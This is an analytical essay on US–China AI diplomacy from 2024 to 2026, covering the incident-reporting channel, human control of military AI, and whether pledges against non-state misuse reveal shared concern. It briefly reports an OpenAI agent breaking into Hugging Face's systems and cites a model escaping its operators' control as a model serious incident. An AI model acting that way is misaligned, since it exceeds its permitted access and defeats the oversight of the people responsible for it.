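| Occasion | Danger in the American account | Danger in the Chinese account | Joint text |
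|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Misuse of AI, including by China | AI's risks in general, and American restrictions | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | The same | None, but matching summaries |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Non-state actors exploiting the best models | No mention of AI in the account of the leaders' talks | None |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | AI incidents that threaten national security | "AI-related risks" | None, but separate announcements |
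| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | Serious AI incidents and misunderstandings | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | AI launching major military operations alone | AI's security risks and loss of human control | None |

None of these Chinese accounts mentions non-state actors, but official summit summaries are short, and Beijing's 2023 initiative on AI governance shows that it worries about such actors. Still, the evidence that the two governments have agreed to do something about terrorists comes almost entirely from American officials, mostly Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

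### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one.

The White House said afterwards that the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). It did not specify the misuse, which could have been surveillance, hacking or something else. This is the only one of the American accounts that describes the Chinese government as misusing AI.

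In its account of the talks, China said that the two sides had discussed AI's risks and global governance, and that the UN should be the main forum for governance. It also complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. So each government had criticized the other in Geneva. They announced no second meeting, and none took place before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi had more success in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese summary included the same point. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner, wording very close to that of China's 2023 initiative.

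The Lima statement covers the two governments' own conduct, unlike a promise about terrorists, and both governments put it in writing. It was probably easy to accept, because neither leader is likely to have wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. The United States had already made a similar promise in 2022 and urged China and Russia to match it.

The statement also covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It does not stop a weapons laboratory from designing a warhead with AI, or a hacking unit from using AI to look for flaws in the other side's command systems.

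### The protocol Bessent announced in Beijing

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the second day Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, as AsiaOne reported.

Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious flaws in the software of banks and other companies, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt the financial system. The Treasury was already working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed the flaws. This helps explain why a finance minister announced an AI agreement, and why he was worried about criminals.

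In the reported interview, Bessent did not mention state hackers, although Anthropic had blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the GTG-1002 campaign six months earlier. He also presented the United States as the stronger party to the protocol. He doubted the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead, and said the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into the protocol and then "roll those out to the world".

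*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the talks on 14 May, mentions Taiwan, trade, agriculture and military communication, but not AI. AsiaNews' *Trump and Xi in Beijing* (2026) notes that the two leaders issued no joint statement on their discussions.

Bessent did not necessarily invent the protocol. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with making the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic, so the subject very probably came up. But Bessent was describing what the governments planned to do, so his interview is good evidence of what Washington wanted and much weaker evidence that Beijing had accepted it.

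### The September agreement

Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier and lead trade negotiator, at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York on 20 September. Bessent called the meeting successful and said it focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe a new proposal for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. They report that experts saw room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations that Chinese companies had stolen AI technology.

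*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept. Leaving out the controls was probably necessary to make any progress, but it also left out the AI danger that China most readily blames on another state, since its own safety framework lists such restrictions as a risk.

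The proposed agenda for further talks reportedly included the spread of cyber and biological capabilities to non-state actors. That item would be the closest the 2026 talks came to an ordinary misuse provision on weapons, but the Chinese government did not mention it in public. Its commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, but the ministry named no risks.

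Trump and Xi met at the White House the same day. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on it, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

The two governments instead announced separately that they would hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents. According to *Urgent* (2026), a notice from China's state news agency, Xinhua, the dialogue is for exchanging views on "AI-related risks and benefits", and the next round will be in November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua still called it AI.

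Bessent and He, who run the dialogue, deal with tariffs and banks, and neither commands soldiers or hackers. They are well placed to discuss criminals who attack the financial system, but not to negotiate limits on their own armed forces.

The two militaries hold separate talks. They met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication and in Shanghai later that month to discuss maritime safety, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Its account of those meetings covers encounters between ships and aircraft and the risk of miscalculation, but does not mention AI.

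### What would count as an incident

The fullest Chinese report on what the November round might cover came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It interviewed people on both sides, including a participant in the unofficial expert dialogues, and Wallstreetcn republished the report as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A source close to the Chinese negotiators said the two sides had very little time in September, so they planned to discuss specific problems in November.

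Yuyuan Tantian expected progress on three subjects:

- a shared way to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk"
- the rules for reporting an incident, such as which incidents qualify, how fast a government must report them, and what happens if it doesn't
- a wider discussion of AI governance in which more countries take part

Its main example of a serious incident is a model that escapes its operators' control, a reasonable concern that TC260 had just covered in version 3.0 of its framework. The danger Bessent described in May is different, because someone who steals a model to attack a bank has it under control.

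The two lists of concerns can fit fairly easily on the same agenda, partly because neither requires a government to discuss what it does on purpose. If a criminal gang uses a model to spread malware, or a company loses control of its agents, the government can warn its rival without admitting to anything. But if the government's own hackers caused the incident, a warning would reveal a secret operation.

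Governments have agreed before to disclose their own embarrassing accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident with one of their nuclear weapons that might cause a detonation. An equivalent rule for AI would require the United States or China to report that one of its own cyber weapons had spread out of control. Neither country has said publicly that the new channel would cover this.

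Bessent described the channel again on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported his announcement, and Sputnik's Chinese service reported more of his remarks. He said the dialogue would protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings between them, and that the channel would let each warn the other promptly of serious incidents.

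In that report of the speech, Bessent no longer mentions non-state actors. He also seems more willing than he was in May to treat China as a partner, and says that the two powers can combine competition with responsible leadership. Preventing misunderstandings is at least partly about states, because one government might mistake an accident or a criminal's attack for an attack by the other. But a government can clear up such a misunderstanding without changing its own hacking programme.

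### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, their third meeting that year, during a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm public remarks about trade, Iran and the leaders' friendship.

The news about AI came a day later, when Bessent gave another interview to CNBC. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of the agreement from the interview, and they are not equivalent:

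- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved

The first version would forbid a drone from selecting and killing a single soldier without human approval. The third would probably allow it if a general had ordered the wider operation, and might allow it even without that order, because one drone strike is unlikely to count as a major operation.

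The American government hasn't explained which version it means or how much a person has to do. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. The difference matters in practice to armies that want to use AI to act faster than the enemy. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The person involved might then do little more than approve them.

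The Chinese account is more cautious. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump he wanted the two countries to cooperate against AI's security risks and to keep the technology "under human control". This is a proposal by Xi and doesn't mention armies, so it is compatible with what Bessent said but does not confirm it.

The understanding is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but there is less evidence that both sides accepted it because, as VOA notes, it appears in no written statement released after the talks. Neither government has published a way to check compliance. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, they have yet to decide which operations count as major. Checking would be difficult even with good rules, because an inspector who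 examines a missile after a strike can't easily tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

### Who decides, and what AI may help to prepare

Even in Bessent's broadest version, the Shenzhen understanding is about who decides to use force. It doesn't limit which weapons or cyber operations a state may use AI to prepare.

In the GTG-1002 campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps. An army that ran an identical campaign would comply with the understanding, because humans would be involved at every important point. An intelligence service might not need to comply, because espionage is not obviously a military operation.

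The Shenzhen understanding also does not apply when a state scientist asks a model for help with a nerve agent or a nuclear warhead, because a human is making the decision.

The understanding would still be worth having if both militaries followed it. Unlike the protocol against non-state actors, it concerns the two governments' own forces. But neither government had to give up much to agree to it. China has said since 2021 that weapons should remain under human control, and the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

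Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had refused to accept a limit on lethal autonomous warfare from Anthropic, one of its suppliers. The US president then reportedly agreed with Xi to a limit on much the same subject. These positions are consistent if the Pentagon objected to letting a company set the limit. But a court could interpret the contract term Anthropic wanted, while each president can decide for himself what he promised in Shenzhen.

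In the same interview, Bessent also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. The report of the interview doesn't make clear whether he meant use by the Chinese state, by criminals, or by anyone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model. In May, by contrast, he had presented misuse, at least by terrorists, as a problem for the two countries to manage together.

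### Since Shenzhen

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to a Taiwanese report, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). No other source seems to confirm this. By the start of December, neither government appeared to have said whether the session had taken place.

Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an essay for the Chinese magazine Caixin, that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would be more concrete than discussing risk in general, and both countries already have rules or guidance to compare. But duties tied to a release would not cover a model that a military laboratory builds and never releases.

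Relations had meanwhile worsened. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. On 30 November three American agencies warned companies about growing risks in China, and Beijing accused them of "malicious smearing", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

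United Daily News' *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry, among other complaints, objected that the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over what the ministry called baseless claims that they had stolen trade secrets. Bessent heads both the department that imposed these sanctions and the American side of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

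## Whether agreement on non-state misuse shows a shared concern

Much of the case for US–China cooperation against terrorists' use of AI comes from experts rather than from either government. *AI risks from non-state actors*, a 2026 collection from the Brookings Institution, contains essays by two American and two Chinese participants in unofficial talks between the institution and Tsinghua University. All four support cooperation, though some are more hopeful than others. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to keep dangerous AI from terrorists could reflect an objection to AI-assisted weapons in general, or only to other people having them.

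### The argument from shared interest

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, argues that the United States and China each have a self-interested reason to stop terrorists and criminals, who could use AI to attack either country's banks or power companies. The two governments are also well placed to do so, since American and Chinese companies develop the vast majority of the best models.

Chan proposes common guidelines on what models should refuse to do in cyber, chemical and biological work. Without them, he expects "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive model in either country. If an American model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and an equally capable Chinese one refuses 60%, an attacker who can use both will choose the Chinese model, and making the American one stricter won't stop him. Each country's protection therefore depends partly on the other's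 rules.

There is some evidence of such a gap. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused bioweapons requests less reliably than American models did. It also cites two academics' warning that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing could affect the world about as much as the COVID pandemic did. Americans would then have reason to worry about an attack on China alone.

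Chan also wants an emergency line between the two governments. If a group attacked one country and made the other look responsible, a quick call could clear this up before anyone retaliated. The line would be useful even between rivals, although a government that expects the other to lie would be less likely to believe a denial.

Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors, replies that two countries are not enough, because attackers can use whichever system has the weakest rules. That is a good reason to bring in more governments, but it doesn't undermine Chan's point about interests.

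A more serious problem is that a potential victim can also be an attacker. Chan worries that small groups may gain abilities that used to belong to sophisticated militaries and large states. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua similarly writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that individuals could gain capabilities once restricted to advanced state laboratories, and that neither China nor the U.S. benefits from such a future. Both are probably right, but a government could agree with them and still have no objection to its own laboratories having these capabilities.

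### Risks that would be catastrophic for everyone

The Forbes essay that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished makes a broader claim, that the powers are starting to agree on AI's deadliest risks. Its best argument is that a few outcomes would be "catastrophic for all of them simultaneously", in the GCSP version's wording. The similarity of the powers' rules is weaker evidence, since most of those rules leave out each government's own forces. The essay adds that international rules on civil aviation and nuclear safety also started with narrow, practical steps.

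If a weapon could cause a disaster that hurts everyone, people have reason to fear it whoever has it. But this applies to some weapons much more than others. A contagious pathogen can spread back to the country that released it, whereas a nerve agent mostly stays where someone uses it, and hackers can often confine an attack to one country's power grid. Even with pathogens, the danger to everyone did not stop the Soviet Union from preparing smallpox as a weapon during the Cold War.

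People who say there is a shared concern do not always mean the same one. Before the May summit, analysts told the Taipei Times (2026) that Trump and Xi both feared AI-designed bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure. But Michael Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong used "a kind of shared concern" to refer to where the AI arms race might lead and whether it could get out of control. A promise about terrorists would not address that concern, because it is about what the two states are doing.

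### Whether the agreement would cost anything

Zheng thinks cooperation against non-state actors is easier than cooperation on military or economic matters, because it depends less on mutual restraint than on shared incentives to stop third parties. Zheng offers this as a reason for optimism, but it also implies, though Zheng does not say so, that we would learn little about either government from an agreement. If a promise limits neither of them, a government that wants to keep its own options open can sign it as easily as one that objects to the weapons in principle.

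A government's signature on a pledge against terrorists' use of AI-assisted weapons would be weak evidence that it objects to those weapons whoever has them. In an invented example, the chance that it does is 50% before it signs. A government with that objection might sign 95% of the time, and one that objects only to other people's weapons might sign 90% of the time, so a signature raises the chance to only about 51%. If the pledge also limited the government's own laboratories, the signing rates might be 60% and 10%, and a signature would raise the chance from 50% to about 86%.

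Supporters of cooperation often insist that it isn't a concession. Qi Haotian of Peking University says so in the Brookings collection, and Kelly and Beall, in *Ahead of Beijing*, say the same about cooperation on AI risks, mainly the loss of human control. This is a sensible way to persuade sceptics at home, but a government's agreement is weaker evidence of shared concern when it gives up little by agreeing.

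China may also hope the talks will bring relief from export controls. Mark Beall discussed AI risks with Communist Party advisers and heads of Chinese AI laboratories. He writes in Townhall (2026) that they complained about American export controls, limits on remote computing and trade blacklists before they asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. They may well have been sincere about the risk, but a government that wanted relief from export controls would have made the same request.

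The best reply to all this is that a serious agreement would require substantial sacrifices. Chan's guidelines would be hard to apply to open-weight models because users can remove the refusals, so developers would have to filter their training data or hold back their most dangerous models. China would probably lose more because its companies rely heavily on open releases.

Specialised biological tools would be harder still to restrict. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found high misuse potential in 23% of the best-performing AI tools for biology, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Restricting these tools would hinder scientists who use them to develop medicines.

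Restrictions can also hurt defenders. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent that had got into Hugging Face's systems.

Sharing intelligence would also carry risks. Chan suggests exchanging examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour and the identities of possible attackers. An American company that did this would show Chinese officials what its monitoring can detect, which would help state hackers like those Anthropic blamed for GTG-1002. Some Chinese scholars also count separatism as a non-state threat, so Beijing might ask about dissidents, and American officials might end up helping to track them.

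Neither government has publicly agreed to take on these burdens. The protocol Bessent described in May was about best practices. Qi wants any cooperation to avoid broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities, and that condition would rule out some of the most burdensome measures.

If China held back a valuable open model because a terrorist could use it, and the United States shared sensitive intelligence to help prevent such misuse, that would be strong evidence that both governments fear terrorists with AI. It would give little reason to think they object to having the same weapons themselves, since a government may sacrifice a great deal to keep a monopoly.

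### The boundary between states and everyone else

Qi also doubts that states and non-state actors are separate enough for rules to cover only non-state actors. Models, data, researchers and open-source tools move between companies, universities and governments, and across borders. He concludes that promises between governments will not be enough, and that companies and research institutions have to take part.

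Technical ability does not separate the two groups very well either. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* describes a small biotech company that used AI to design a new protein coat for a harmless virus. The coat let the virus deliver DNA to 94% of the brain neurons of test mice. The company wanted to treat brain diseases, but someone could use a similar method to change which organ a dangerous virus attacks. According to the article, states, companies and even some university laboratories could easily do work on this scale.

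Proxies, who do a government's work without being part of it, are the most familiar example of actors who cross the line between state and non-state. In 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company. The department said the company sometimes broke into computers at the request of Chinese security agencies, and at other times did so on its own initiative and then tried to sell the agencies what it had stolen. Under Resolution 1540's definition, the same employee could be a state actor when doing requested work and a non-state actor when the company acted on its own initiative. An agreement against non-state misuse would cover only the second kind of work, and the government best placed to stop it would also be a possible customer.

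Stolen model weights, the files that make up a trained model, can pass between states and non-state groups in either direction. A criminal gang might steal them and sell them to an intelligence service, or a service might steal them and give them to a contractor. The Forbes essay suggests treating weight theft as a serious incident that companies should report within about 72 hours. If the American and Chinese governments shared these reports, Washington might notify Beijing of a theft that Chinese intelligence had committed.

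A promise to keep models from terrorists gives each government a reason to guard its own companies' models, but no reason to stop trying to steal the other's.

Military tools also leak. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool for attacking Windows computers that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed. Within weeks someone had built it into WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals and Chinese petrol stations. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. A leaked AI agent that could find new software flaws would probably be worse, because fixing one flaw would not make it useless.

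Biological material can escape from a government programme as well. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although some scientists still doubt it.

A government that really wanted to keep these capabilities from terrorists would have to pay attention to its own contractors, spies and laboratories. It could secure its weapons without giving them up, as nuclear powers do, and Resolution 1540 requires little more. But this works better for warheads than for software, because a thief can copy a file without anyone noticing, and victims may discover a hacking tool whenever someone uses it.

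Zheng's nuclear comparison also partly undercuts the case for starting with terrorists. Zheng writes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was mainly about what states did, and that over decades it indirectly made it harder for anyone else to get nuclear technology. The AI proposals start with non-state actors instead. But the treaty let five countries keep their bombs, so it didn't restrain states equally.

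### What the International AI Safety Report means by misuse

In her September article, Xiao recommends organising the US–China dialogue around three categories from Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report*. She calls them misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. But Bengio and colleagues call the first category "malicious use" and do not limit it to non-state actors. They say there is strong evidence that criminal groups and "state-sponsored attackers" use AI in cyber operations. They discuss biological and chemical weapons mostly in relation to novices, but also mention a debate over whether AI mainly helps people who already have expertise.

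Xiao's narrower label may just be a convenient summary, but governments that adopted it would drop state hackers from the category while appearing to follow an international scientific report.

Xiao's proposals are broader than their label. She wants the two governments to identify protected types of critical infrastructure and to explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. Terrorists would not follow such lists, so the lists would mainly be useful if they also guided the two governments' own hackers. She separately mentions cooperation against terrorists, criminal groups and "other malicious nonstate actors".

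"Non-state misuse" may be partly a tactful heading under which officials could start to discuss what states do without accusing each other. The Standard's editorial *Algorithmic brinkmanship* claims that Beijing wants assurances against Western cyber operations that use AI. If so, Xiao's lists would be a way to ask for them. But unless the text says that it covers government agencies, either side could later insist that it applied only to gangs.

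### The argument from rivalry

Michael O'Hanlon, a defence specialist at Brookings, likes Chan's proposals but doubts that they will be enough. Laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that help inspectors count missiles, and governments have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. He thinks measures against illicit activity are likely to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose "rather than deploying advanced technologies against one another", and he ends by calling for a settlement between China and Taiwan.

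That seems too strong as a general rule. The United States and the Soviet Union helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty while aiming missiles at each other. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two countries also worked together on ways to verify arms control. Rivals can cooperate on a narrow problem if both want the result. O'Hanlon is more convincing about whether such cooperation lasts, since the US–Russian initiative on nuclear terrorism stopped its official work after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

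AI makes it harder to separate the narrow problem of non-state misuse from the U.S.-China rivalry. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, both countries want the best commercial models to prevail over each other, and both fear the security threats those models create. Qi, writing in the June collection by Xiao and colleagues, calls the contest for military AI a "classic zero-sum dynamic" in which neither side will make concessions on its own initiative. On the American side, Republican senator Ted Cruz was clearly concerned with who holds the weapons when he said he would rather have American "killer robots" than Chinese ones, as CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports.

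Rivalry might also make the biological danger worse. Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, argues in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* that a state's perceptions may affect its decision to seek a bioweapon more than AI's capabilities do. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, so a government needs a strategic reason to want one. Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival and carry suspicion from one subject to another.

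American politicians and executives are calling for the United States to keep its lead in AI and deny China its benefits, and some of them also warn that it could end humanity. Paxton thinks Chinese leaders might see this as a threat and revise their view of American intentions on bioweapons too. This is a security dilemma, in which one country's attempts to protect itself look threatening to the other and both end up less safe.

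The argument is plausible, but Paxton offers it as a possibility and cites no Chinese official who has drawn this conclusion. A bioweapon would also be a strange response to falling behind in AI. But the reverse suspicion already exists, since the US State Department is concerned about the Chinese military's use of AI in biological research.

Wormuth is more hopeful than her colleague. Before the May summit, she wrote in *NTI CEO Christine Wormuth on Opportunities to Strengthen Security Through Cooperation* that Trump and Xi had common interests and could reduce nuclear and biological risks. She and her colleague can both be right. In a security dilemma, each side might prefer that nobody had the weapon and still prepare for one, because it can't be sure what the other is doing. A government's refusal to limit itself is therefore also ambiguous evidence, since the government may want the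 weapon or may expect the other side to cheat.

American officials do expect cheating. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that, before the September summit, top officials doubted anyone could credibly enforce or verify an AI agreement with China. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) goes further and calls demands for an international agreement on AI and bioweapons "disconnected from reality".

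### Commitments that would tell the two concerns apart

The most informative commitments would be those a government would dislike if it cared only about who holds the weapons. They would also have to give outsiders something to observe.

| Commitment | Would a government accept it if it feared only other people's weapons? | What outsiders could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Share methods for testing models | Yes | Meetings and published methods |
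| Keep the best models from terrorists | Yes | Rules for companies, arrests |
| Prosecute hackers who also work for its own agencies | Probably not | Court cases |
| Spare listed infrastructure from its own cyber operations | Reluctantly | Attacks, but not always who was responsible |
| Report its own cyber tools if they spread out of control | Probably not | The published scope of the incident channel |
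| Declare how its biodefence laboratories use advanced models | Reluctantly | The declarations |

Before he went to Shenzhen, Bessent named sharing test methods as one of the aims of the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Sharing them is worth doing, but it would not distinguish between the two concerns.

An incident channel could do so if its rules covered accidents with a government's own tools. Qi suggests a short form for reports between the two countries, listing the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about who caused it, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain it. He wants officials to use it to find out whether an anomaly is real and spreading, not to settle blame. A government could fill in most of this form about its own escaped software without explaining what the software was for.

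Xiao's list of protected infrastructure would be a better test if it expressly applied to military and intelligence agencies. Hospitals and power companies would notice many violations, although attackers could hide and spies could enter a network without damaging it. If both governments signed such a list and attacks on those targets continued, the signatures would be much weaker evidence of a shared concern.

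Biodefence declarations might be the easiest place to start. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention already exchange information each year about their biodefence programmes, and could add which laboratories use advanced AI models and for what general purpose. A government with a secret weapons programme could lie, so a declaration would be only modest evidence of good intentions. But it would reveal much less than an inspection, and a government that refused to make one could not easily justify its refusal by citing the risk that its rival would cheat.
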